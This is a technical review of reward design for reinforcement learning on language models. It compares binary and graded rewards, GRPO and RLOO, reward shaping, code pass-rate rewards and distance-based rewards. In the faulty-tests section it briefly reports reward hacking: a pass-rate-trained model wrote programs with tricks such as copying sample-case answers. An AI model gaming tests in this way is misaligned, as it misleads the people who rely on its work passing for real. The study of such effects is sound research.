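∇J = E[R(y)∇log π(y)]

where E is the average over answers that the model samples. The training program can therefore estimate it from a few rollouts. It finds the parameter change that would make each rollout more likely, multiplies it by the reward and takes the average. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues for treating a whole answer as a single action in this way, because the reward arrives only at the end.

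Subtracting a baseline b from every reward leaves this average unchanged, provided that b does not depend on the answer. The probabilities always add up to 1, so no update can make every answer more likely at once. A good baseline makes the estimate less noisy. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other rollouts:

RLOO advantage = reward − average reward of the other rollouts

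GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the average of the whole group and then rescales the result:

GRPO advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Including the rollout itself in the average makes little difference, much less than dividing by the standard deviation does. As Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, including it only multiplies every advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of rollouts, and a slightly higher learning rate cancels that out.

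### Groups without a signal

A group with equal rewards gives no signal under either method, like the three wrong sums scored by exact match. With a binary reward and a success rate of p, the probability of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With 16 rollouts per group, 85% of groups contain no success when the success rate is 1%, and 85% contain no failure when it is 99%. At 50%, only about one group in 33,000 has no signal.

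Ties are much rarer with partial credit. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability 0.4, independently. It gets the whole answer right 1% of the time, so in 85% of groups of 16 rollouts, every answer is wrong and exact match gives no signal. If the reward is the share of correct digits, all 16 rollouts tie only about once in 24 million groups. Partial credit does not help when every answer in a group is correct, because they all get a reward of 1 under either scheme.

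Bay and Yearick estimated how common such groups would be on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with success rates from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44% of groups would have no signal with 8 rollouts, 32% with 16, and 17% with 64. They say that no group size would produce a signal on 11% of the problems, because the model got them right either every time or never. That is too pessimistic for some of them, since a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of 64 straight failures.

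DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups that give no learning signal and samples new ones. Bay and Yearick compared it with GRPO in a simulation of 6,000 problems. DAPO learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not help with another, although it might in a real model.

A group that contains both right and wrong answers provides a learning signal, but it can still lack any example of a rare correct solution. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) calculated how often this happens in *F-GRPO*. If a model succeeds half the time, and one attempt in 100 uses the rare solution, it happens in 49% of groups of 2, 92% of groups of 8, 72% of groups of 32 and 8% of groups of 256. In such a group, a binary reward strengthens the common correct solutions, and the rare one may become less likely. Plyusov and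 colleagues therefore gave less weight to groups with many successes. For a 7-billion-parameter model and groups of 8, this raised the chance of solving a maths problem at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%.

### Small differences and large updates

GRPO's division removes the scale of the rewards. In each of these groups, one rollout scores higher than three equal ones:

| Rewards | GRPO, best rollout | GRPO, each other rollout | RLOO, best rollout | RLOO, each other rollout |
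|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 0.84, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| 0.21, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

Under GRPO, an answer that scores 0.01 more than the others gets the same push as a fully correct answer among three failures. Under RLOO, its push is a hundred times weaker. (GRPO programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the 1.73 in the last row becomes 1.69.)

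Binary rewards limit this effect because their standard deviation can take only a few values. In a group of 8 with at least one success and one failure, it lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, prove that the factor can be far larger for fractional rewards. They trained models to recommend films, using replies to requests on Reddit. One possible reward for a film is the share of repliers who named it. Suppose 40 people replied and only one of the model's lists contains a film that any of them named. That film gets the same advantage whether one person or all 40 named it.

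In one of their runs with this reward, the model drifted so far from its starting point that training failed. A different model trained normally once they controlled the length of the lists, and it did about as well as it did with a binary reward. Li and colleagues therefore describe the fortyfold amplification as a worst case.

GRPO treats noise in the grading the same way as real differences in quality. If a language model grades four equally good essays as 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, GRPO strongly reinforces the first. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. All else being equal, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples that limit.

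Random noise does less damage than this suggests, because it favours different essays each time and tends to cancel out over many groups. A consistent bias doesn't cancel out, so if the grader always gives longer essays an extra 0.01, GRPO can turn that into a strong push towards length whenever the essays are otherwise equal. Binary graders also make mistakes. If one accepts a wrong answer in a group where the other three answers fail, both GRPO and RLOO reinforce it as if it were correct.

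Removing the division has a drawback too, because it reduces the influence of hard questions. Bay and Yearick show that, with binary rewards, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation σ, and that without the division it is proportional to σ². With 16 rollouts, σ is 0.24 if one is correct and 0.5 if eight are. A question with one correct rollout therefore has about half as much influence as a question with eight under GRPO, but less than a quarter as much without the division. In their simulation, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 99%, compared with 88% for the version without the division.

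The division can also keep one reward from outweighing another. In an experiment in *GDPO* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the correct format. GRPO raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 5% to 76%. Without the division, that share fell to 0%, and average accuracy was about one percentage point lower. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that GRPO's scaling may explain why, when models learn to write programs, partial credit speeds up early training more under GRPO than under RLOO.

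### Different rewards favour different answers

Binary and graded rewards can lead to different behaviour even with perfect estimates of the gradient. Suppose one model writes programs that pass all their tests 40% of the time and none of them otherwise, while another always passes exactly 80% of the tests. With a binary reward, the first model averages 0.4 and the second 0. If the reward is the pass rate, the first still averages 0.4 but the second averages 0.8. Under the pass-rate reward, switching to the all-or-nothing approach would increase the second model's average reward only if it then produced fully correct programs more than 80% of the time.

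The same conflict can arise over a single answer when the model is uncertain. Suppose it has to recall a five-digit number, and everything it knows leaves a 40% chance that the number is 40,962, a 30% chance that it is 40,852 and a 30% chance that it is 40,872. Here is how four possible answers would do on average:

| Answer | Chance of exact match | Expected digits correct | Expected absolute error |
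|---|---|---|---|
| 40,962 | 40% | 3.8 | 60 |
| 40,852 | 30% | 3.9 | 50 |
| 40,872 | 30% | 3.9 | 42 |
| 40,862 | 0% | 4.0 | 46 |

An exact-match reward favours 40,962, and a reward based on absolute error favours 40,872. A reward that counts correct digits favours 40,862, which combines the most likely digit in each position but is certain to be wrong.

If the model knew the number, all three rewards would favour the same answer. The conflict arises only when a perfect answer is out of reach, but that is the usual situation in training. (Whether a model should guess at all when it is unsure is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

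A badly chosen graded reward can make a model worse. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used GRPO to train a model with 3 billion parameters to write long answers. GPT-4 rated 53% of the original model's answers as good. That share fell to 41% when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, and rose to 71% when the reward instead came from a small model that predicts quality ratings. Both rewards were graded, so the difference came from what they measured.

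### Intermediate rewards that preserve the best policy

Rewards for partial progress had side effects long before language models existed. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

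Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which extra rewards avoid this problem. They give each state s a potential Φ(s), which might be an estimate of progress so far. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount on later rewards, taken as 1 from here on. A rider who goes in a circle returns to the same potential, so the bonuses add up to zero.

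The bonuses also cancel over a complete attempt, because each step adds the potential that the next step subtracts. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that only the two ends remain:

total with bonuses = original total + Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Φ(start) is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cannot favour any answer, but Φ(end) can, so it must be zero wherever an attempt may finish. Every policy's expected total reward then shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same, even among imperfect ones. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus, apart from rescaling the rewards, can change the best policy in some problems.

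For example, suppose a model writes 40,952 from left to right when the correct answer is 40,962. If the potential is the share of the five digits correct so far, the bonuses are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8. When the answer ends, the potential drops to zero and the final bonus is −0.8, so the total is 0, as it is under exact match. A correct answer gains and then loses 1 in bonuses, and keeps its exact-match reward of 1.

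Ordinary partial credit does not meet the condition because it never subtracts the 0.8 afterward. In an example from Grześ, an attempt can end in a state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Unless the final potential is set to zero, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the state with the lower reward gets the higher total.

Partial credit that fails the condition may still do no harm, but this isn't guaranteed. Meeting the condition has a drawback for methods that give one reward to a whole answer, as the basic versions of GRPO and RLOO do. Once the bonuses cancel, all wrong answers have the same total again, so a group of them gives no signal. Potential-based bonuses can help only if the training method credits each step separately.

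### Tasks where every attempt fails

One way to credit separate steps is to use the chance of eventual success as the potential. The VinePPO method estimates this chance by sampling several continuations before and after each step, and credits the step with the change in their success rate. But if every continuation fails, all the estimates are zero.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this and three other methods on a task their model could not do at all. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received a list of connections in a star-shaped network and had to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The hard version had ten branches of ten nodes each, and only the exact path earned a reward.

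The other methods were GRPO without the division (known as Dr. GRPO), a method that trains for at least one success in several attempts, and Progress Rewards, which uses a second model to estimate the value of each step. All four stayed at a 0% success rate. But they all learned a version with three branches of three nodes, where the model started at about 20%, so the failures were probably not simple programming errors.

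Lack of signal was only part of the problem. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried Progress Rewards with helper models that could solve 65% or 85% of the hard networks. Steps then received non-zero credit about half the time or more, but the trained model still failed and often repeated the same characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers behaved too differently from the model in training. A step that sets up a capable helper to succeed may be useless to a model that cannot finish the path.

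Adding easier examples to the training data enabled a model to solve most of the hard networks, with no change to the reward or the training method. A model trained on equal numbers of hard networks and easier ones with five branches of five nodes solved about 85% of the hard networks. A model trained only on the easier networks solved about 65% of the hard ones.

The examples could also be too easy. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches, and with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up a single connection. Neither strategy helped on the hard networks. But mixing all three easier types with the hard one worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which examples will help.

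The study covers one artificial task and one small model, with only five rollouts per group, and it did not test ordinary partial credit, such as a reward for the share of nodes in the right place. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides some evidence that partial credit could help. It reports that, after training that included a warm-up with denser rewards, models learned families of programming problems they had previously failed in every one of many attempts. Accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly to almost 100%. The training also included easier problems and reused earlier attempts, so partial credit may explain only part of the improvement.

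## Does rewarding partly correct code produce more correct programs?

Programming is a natural place to try partial credit because training problems usually come with dozens of tests. The binary reward is given only for a full pass, when the program passes every test. The obvious graded alternative is the pass rate, the share of tests the program passes.

### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues trained three models on 3,521 Python problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode and tested them on 403 newer ones. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem. The runs in each pair differed only in their reward. The table uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test.

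| Model and training method | pass@1, binary reward | pass@1, pass-rate reward | pass@16, binary reward | pass@16, pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

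In the first pair, training with the pass-rate reward gave clearly better results early on, but the advantage didn't last. By the end, pass@1 with that reward was equal or lower in all four pairs, and pass@16 was about two points lower.

The individual gaps are small. In the first pair, the model trained with the binary reward solved 15 test problems that the other model missed, and missed 8 that the other solved. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The agreement between the four pairs is stronger evidence, although all four were tested on the same problems. At the least, a large benefit from partial credit looks unlikely in this setting.

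Partial credit also did little for the hard problems it was supposed to help with. The two models in the first pair had the same result on 97% of the training problems, including 774 that neither could solve.

Li and colleagues tried two refinements on the same model. Giving harder tests more weight led to a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Using the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the rest led to 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the binary reward throughout. They kept the other training settings the same for every reward, so some of these rewards might do better with different settings.

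Two AI developers have published shorter comparisons, with opposite results. In *Magistral*, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 updates. With the pass-rate reward, they discarded only a third as much data for lack of a training signal, but the model finished 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than with a binary reward. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports a LiveCodeBench score of 61.0 with the pass-rate reward and 59.2 with a binary one. That comparison stopped after 100 updates, so the difference may be the same early lead that Li and colleagues saw disappear.

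### Why a higher pass rate can mislead

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that programs tended to pass or fail all their tests together, so the pass rate was hardly graded in practice. Among the groups of rollouts that gave any signal, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47% of the programs had a score strictly between 0 and 1.

They then checked whether the updates pointed towards correct programs. From an early stage of training with the pass-rate reward, they took 392 problems on which all 16 rollouts had failed at least one test. For each problem they had a correct program written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The procedure was:

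1. Record the log-probability that the model gives to the correct program.
2. Make one small GRPO update, using only the 16 failed programs and their pass rates.
3. Record the log-probability again.

On average, partial credit hardly changed the likelihood of the correct program, which should have risen if partial credit leads towards full correctness. A binary reward would have changed nothing, since every rollout scored 0 under it. But when Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, the original became noticeably more likely under both rewards.

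Updating the model on one failed program at a time moved it towards the correct solution for some programs and away from it for others in the same group, so the effects largely cancelled out.

This test tracks only one correct program over a single step, but an update might make a different correct program more likely or teach the model something that becomes useful only later.

A program can score well without being close to correct. In one example, the task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied the whole grid into one number, then divided it by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests before the numbers became so large that it ran out of time. Fixing it requires a different algorithm, because division does not generally work on remainders. Another program took a more promising approach but passed fewer tests because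 of a logical error. The pass-rate reward reinforced the first program and discouraged the second.

To find out how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one. They called a program helpful if it was close to the correct solution and needed only small repairs, and harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or relied on tricks that happened to suit the tests. Both kinds appeared on 318 of the 392 problems. On 116 of those 318, the best harmful program had a higher pass rate than the best helpful one. On 225 of the 392, the update strengthened at least one harmful program while weakening at least one helpful one.

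The second figure depends heavily on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, these conflicts appeared on 57% of problems when it could see each program's pass rate and 42% when it could not. With GPT-5.4, they appeared on only 21% to 27%, depending on the instructions. The first figure varied less, from 29% to 37% across all the versions tested. The labels are also debatable, since a different algorithm may be a good way to solve the problem.

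The pass rate is therefore a noisy but somewhat informative measure of how close a program is to being correct. On 202 of the 318 problems, the best helpful program did at least as well as the best harmful one.

### From no full passes to nearly all

The best evidence for partial credit comes from problems a model cannot solve at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues wrote puzzles in a new programming language, based on the old online game Manufactoria. Each program directs robots through a factory according to the coloured tape each robot carries. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts.

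Training with only a binary reward produced no improvement because no rollout ever received a reward. With only the pass rate as the reward, programs passed more tests for about 100 updates and then stopped improving, with less than 0.01% of them fully correct. A third approach started with the pass rate and then switched to the binary reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about another 450 updates, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

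Changing the reward was enough to produce this result. Separate experiments tested reusing earlier successes and preparing the model on easier puzzles. Reusing successes made the jump happen earlier but slowed the improvement that followed.

The pass rate probably stalled because a program can do well on these tests without recognising the pattern. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is the right answer. A binary reward gives such a program zero, so once a few programs pass every test, the update reinforces only those.

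The jump may be the moment when the model discovers the key strategy, as Sun and colleagues describe it, but gradual learning could also produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. Each update used 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.01% yields about one success every 13 updates, while 1% yields about eight per update. More successes make the updates stronger, which leads to more successes. In a simplified model where a single number controls the success rate, GRPO with 16 rollouts per group raises a rate of 50% roughly 300 times as fast as a rate of 1%.

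The same pattern appeared on these puzzles with a different model, Nemotron-14B. It also appeared when Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained to simulate bouncing balls, where a binary reward was enough because the model could already solve some of the easiest problems. On another family of tape puzzles, which the model occasionally solved before training, learning was faster and steadier when the first 100 updates rewarded the pass rate.

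But the method failed on a harder family of problems in the same language. The share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program. Partial credit can bring a model close enough to succeed by chance, but only if programs that pass more tests are also more likely to lead to a full pass.

Training on some other puzzles could have the same effect. After training on puzzles about matching patterns, the model went on to master the target family, but puzzles of similar difficulty about comparing numbers did not help.

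### Giving tests different weights

Weighting the tests might help if the pass rate is misleading because it counts every test equally. *MiMo* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model, describes a reward based on this idea, which comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for completing parts of a problem. The developers sort tests into difficulty levels by how often programs from several models pass them. In the strict version, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test at that level and at all easier levels. In the soft version, each test passed earns a share of its level's points.

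Li and colleagues based their weighted reward on MiMo's. They warn that it may not be a faithful copy, because important details of the original are not public.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, argue that difficulty weights are not enough when easy tests greatly outnumber hard ones. They examined TACO, a collection of programming problems, using programs that Qwen3-8B wrote before training. On 53% of the problems, more than nine in ten tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the programs passed them. Their method, VeRPO, gives each test the weight

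weight = e^(−2s) / (number of tests with similar s)

where s is the share of current programs that pass the test. The top of the fraction favours hard tests, and the bottom stops a large block of similar tests from dominating. (The actual method uses a smoothed count.) Here is one of their examples, in which 95% of programs pass each easy test and 20% pass each hard one:

| | Program A | Program B |
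|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed, out of 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Hard tests passed, out of 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pass rate | 82% | 50% |
| Reward with difficulty weights only | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Reward with VeRPO's weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

B is not obviously closer to a correct program, since it fails half of the easy tests. Whether these weights are justified therefore depends on their effect in training.

Easy tests cause trouble only when programs differ on them. If every program in a group passes a test, the test adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average. Easy tests have a large effect when a single mistake makes a program fail many of them.

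VeRPO also keeps a binary reward for a full pass. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with it and compared the result with ordinary GRPO. When the model had a single attempt at each problem, pass@1 rose by an average of 1.26 points over six benchmarks. When it had up to four attempts, with test results in between, the average gain was 3.12 points. The largest gain was 8.83 points, on problems from the contest site Codeforces. There they also tested parts of the method separately:

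| Reward | pass@1 on Codeforces problems |
|---|---|
| Binary reward, ordinary GRPO | 31.6% |
| Pass rate alone | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests alone | 37.6% |
| VeRPO without weighted tests | 34.7% |
| VeRPO with the pass rate in place of weighted tests | 35.8% |
| Full VeRPO | 40.4% |

About three points of the gain came from VeRPO's other changes, such as giving more reward to solutions found in fewer attempts. The plain pass rate added one more point, while the weighted tests added nearly six.

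*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit when training an AI agent to fix reported problems in real software. Most tests for these tasks check features that already work, and only a few check the requested fix. With 95 old tests and 5 new ones, an agent that changes nothing passes 95%, while one that makes the fix but breaks six old tests passes 94%. Rewarding the pass rate can therefore discourage the agent from changing anything.

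Training with the plain pass rate quickly collapsed, and difficulty weights like MiMo's also led to a clear drop. With weights like VeRPO's, the agent solved 34.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, compared with 34.6% with a binary reward. On the more complex SWE-bench Pro, it solved 19.5%, compared with 16.5% with the binary reward.

CodeLift's reward did best on both, with 38.3% and 20.2%. It treats tests as one if exactly the same attempted fixes pass them, so a hundred copies of a trivial check count once. It gives more weight to tests that fewer kinds of attempt pass. It also credits useful intermediate versions of the code, even if the agent spoils them later. Adding this credit for intermediate versions to a simpler reward raised the score on SWE-bench Pro by 2.4 points, so it may account for most of CodeLift's gain there. On SWE-bench Verified it added only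 1.1 points, which suggests that the weighting mattered more there.

### Faulty tests

Partial credit may also help when some tests are wrong. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that 5.27% of the expected answers in its automatically written tests were incorrect. If such errors are independent, a problem with 20 tests has a 34% chance of having no incorrect answers. On the other 66% of problems, a correct program would score 0 under a binary reward and about 0.92 on average if the reward were the pass rate.

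Better tests have helped more than partial credit. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) created tests designed to catch nearly correct programs. With a binary reward, switching to these tests raised Qwen3-32B's LiveCodeBench score from 65.4 to 67.8. Adding partial credit then raised it to 68.4, but made almost no difference on Codeforces problems (38.50 against 38.47).

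Their reward is 1.1 for a program that passes every test, at most 0.1 for one that passes some, and −0.1 for one that passes none. The low cap on partial credit matters only in groups where at least one program passes every test. In other groups, GRPO's rescaling enlarges the differences between partial scores, which cancels the cap's effect.

Partial credit could also encourage programs that aim to pass the tests without solving the problem. In a manual check of 700 programs from X-Coder's model, which was trained with the pass rate as its reward, 60 contained tricks such as copying the answers to the sample cases. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test, so the tricks did not inflate the benchmark result. Without a model trained on a binary reward for comparison, we cannot tell whether rewarding the pass rate caused the tricks.

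### Why the results differ

No experiment has varied the starting success rate, the tests and the type of task together, so any explanation of the conflicting results is partly inference.

The clearest difference is the starting success rate. On the tape puzzles, a binary reward had no successes to reinforce until partial credit produced the first full passes. Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of their training problems, so a binary reward could reinforce those solutions from the start. But this can't be the whole explanation, because their collection also included 774 problems that stayed unsolved under either reward.

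The two sets of problems were also built differently. Sun and colleagues' 742 puzzles all needed variations on the same program, so solving one taught the model something about the rest. Each puzzle came up about 29 times during the 450 flat updates alone. The LiveCodeBench and LeetCode problems call for many different algorithms, so a rare success on one probably taught the model little about the next, and each came up only about 14 times in the whole run. These differences may be why Li and colleagues gained nothing from switching from the pass rate to a binary reward, even though the switch was decisive on the puzzles.

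Differences in the tests could explain why weighting helped in some studies and not in others. Li and colleagues fixed their weights before training and ignored how many tests were alike. VeRPO updates its weights as the model improves, corrects for groups of similar tests and keeps a separate reward for a full pass. The correction seems to matter, since models trained with difficulty weights but neither the correction nor the full-pass reward scored 30.3% on LiveCodeBench, slightly below the 30.5% for ordinary GRPO, although they did better on Codeforces problems.

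A binary reward gives no signal when every program in a group fails, so a developer might use partial credit only for those groups. But Li and colleagues found that pass-rate updates barely moved the model towards a correct solution in those groups. The tape puzzles show that such updates can still be worth making if the tests reward steps towards a full solution and the model gets enough practice on similar problems.

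## What do distance-based rewards teach?

Unlike test pass rates, distance-based rewards suit numbers, positions and text, where a wrong answer can be near the reference or far from it. When a model is unsure, they can favour a different answer from the one exact match favours, as with the half-remembered five-digit number.

### The best answer when a model is unsure

Suppose that, given everything a model knows, the answer to a question has a 40% chance of being 10, a 30% chance of being 20 and a 30% chance of being 24. The table shows which answer earns the highest reward on average under each of five reward functions.

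| Reward | Best answer | Chance that it is exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 10 | 40% |
| Minus the absolute error | 20 | 30% |
| Minus the squared error | 17.2 | 0% |
| 1 for any answer within 2 of the reference, otherwise 0 | 22 | 0% |
| A bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 | 21.2 | 0% |

Exact match favours the most likely value, or mode, while absolute error favours the median. Raising an answer slightly brings it closer to every larger value and takes it further from every smaller one, so raising it reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it. Here 60% lies above 10 but only 30% lies above 20, so the best answer is 20.

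The average squared error is lowest at the mean, which is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 24 = 17.2. Squaring penalises large mistakes heavily. If the model answers 10 and the correct answer is 24, the error of 14 counts as 196. The average squared error is 89 for an answer of 10, 45 for 20 and 37 for 17.2, even though the model assigns zero probability to 17.2 being correct.

A tolerance band gives a binary reward, but it can favour a compromise too. An answer of 22 is within 2 of both 20 and 24, so it succeeds 60% of the time. If the band shrinks to 1, the best answer is 10 again, and if it widens to 7, an answer of 17 always succeeds. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) reward falls smoothly on both sides of the reference. A very narrow one favours the mode and a very wide one favours the mean.

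A caterer who expects 10, 20 or 24 guests might sensibly cook for 20, but nobody can deliver a parcel to number 17.2.

All of this assumes that training maximises the average reward. GRPO's rescaling can shift the best answer.

### Numbers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Perception-Time Scaling to Multimodal Reasoning Models*, used a distance-based reward to teach models to estimate lengths, perimeters and areas in pictures of coloured shapes. If the correct value is d and the model answers o, the reward is

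e^(−α|o − d|/d)

where α sets how steeply the reward falls. They used α = 3. One test question asks for the ratio of the picture's height to the shortest side of a purple triangle, and the correct value is 8.21. An answer of 8.4 would earn 0.93, an answer of 2 would earn 0.10 and an answer of 26.67 would earn 0.001. Exact match would give all three 0.

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, came within 10% of the correct value on 8.0% of the 300 test questions. Reinforcement learning alone raised that share to 40.7%. When Li and colleagues first taught the model to measure each length step by step against a reference line, reinforcement learning raised the share to 64.7%. The improvement carried over to a related test, scored right or wrong, in which the model compares two lines in a diagram, and accuracy rose from 59.8% to 78.7%.

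These figures cannot show how much the distance-based reward contributed, because Li and colleagues did not train a model with a binary one. They did vary the shape of the reward:

| Reward | Answers within 10% |
|---|---|
| Exponential, α = 1 | 53.0% |
| Exponential, α = 3 | 64.7% |
| Exponential, α = 5 | 36.0% |
| Linear | 60.0% |

With 300 questions, chance could easily explain the gap between 60.0% and 64.7%, but not the drop to 36.0%. At α = 5, an answer that is 50% off earns 0.08 and one that is 100% off earns 0.007, so poor answers earn almost the same reward, as they do under exact match. That may not be the whole explanation, because GRPO, which Li and colleagues used, magnifies small differences in reward when a group contains no better answers.

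Steepness also affects which answer is best under uncertainty. Suppose a length is 10 with probability 0.4 and 20 with probability 0.6. The mode and median are both 20, but the average relative error is 40% for an answer of 20 and 30% for an answer of 10. Relative error favours low guesses because an underestimate cannot be more than 100% off, while an overestimate can be off by any amount. With α = 1, the exponential reward also narrowly favours 10 (an average of 0.76 against 0.75), but with α = 3 it favours 20 (0.62 against 0.53).

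Relative error also has a problem with scale. Li and colleagues point out that a 10% error is 0.002 when the correct value is 0.02, and 5 when it is 50, so the same reward can require very different precision. They therefore trained first on 3,000 questions with values below 1, then on 3,000 with a wider range. Without this step, 58.0% of answers were within 10% of the correct value, although chance could account for some of that difference too.

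Absolute error has the opposite weakness. If the correct value is 0.02, an answer of 0.04 counts as excellent even though it is twice the correct value, while an answer of 45 counts as poor if the correct value is 50. With RLOO, questions with large values would then dominate the updates. GRPO removes this imbalance if the reward is linear in the error. All the rollouts for a question share the same correct value, so dividing their errors by it only changes the scale of the group's rewards, which GRPO cancels. Li and colleagues' reward is exponential, so the scale doesn't cancel and the choice between absolute and relative error still matters.

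Some researchers combine numerical distance with other goals. In *World2VLM*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work out how a camera moved between two views. Their reward has up to five terms, one of which scores the accuracy of distances and angles. Training with this reward raised the average score on four spatial reasoning benchmarks from 46.8% to 52.1%, but that result doesn't show how much the numerical term contributed.

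### Clicks and boxes

A model that operates a computer must turn an instruction such as "open the color picker" into a point on the screen. The click works if it lands anywhere inside the right element, so the final metric is binary, but a miss can be near or far. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tried three kinds of reward for this task.

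Feizi and colleagues' continuous reward was 1 minus the distance from the click to the element, as a share of the greatest distance possible on that screen. They dropped it because it gave a weak training signal, though they publish no results for it. Their explanation is plausible because a near miss earns almost as much as a hit. If the greatest possible distance is 2,000 pixels, a hit earns 1, a click 20 pixels outside the element earns 0.99, and a click 1,000 pixels away earns 0.5. They trained with RLOO, so groups containing a distant miss would dominate the updates, and the difference between a near miss and a hit would have little effect. Yet about half of the errors their models made on the training data were near misses, within a tenth of the greatest possible distance.

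A distance reward can also encourage clicks that hit nothing. If two buttons look alike and either could be the right one, a click anywhere between them earns about as much on average as a click on one of them. With squared distance, the best click would be halfway between them.

Feizi and colleagues settled on a reward with six levels. A miss costs 0.1, 0.5 or 1 depending on its distance, and a hit earns 0.1, 0.5 or 1 depending on how far inside the element it lands. They compared this with rewards of two, four and eight levels on an early version of their smaller model, which has 3 billion parameters. The two-level version is an ordinary binary reward. The results are percentages of correct clicks:

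| Levels | MMBench-GUI | OSWorld-G | ScreenSpot-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0 | 62.1 | 52.4 | 65.1 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 62.6 | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| 6 | 81.0 | 63.1 | 51.6 | 65.2 |
| 8 | 80.6 | 61.5 | 52.3 | 64.8 |

The model trained with the six-level reward scored a point higher on OSWorld-G than the one trained with the binary reward, and nearly a point lower on ScreenSpot-Pro. This is the cleanest comparison available for positions, and it showed no benefit from grading the distance.

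In the final models, the whole reinforcement learning stage added only 2.0 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the 7-billion-parameter one, averaged over five benchmarks, so the choice of reward had little room to make a difference. Most of the models' skill came from earlier training on 700,000 examples.

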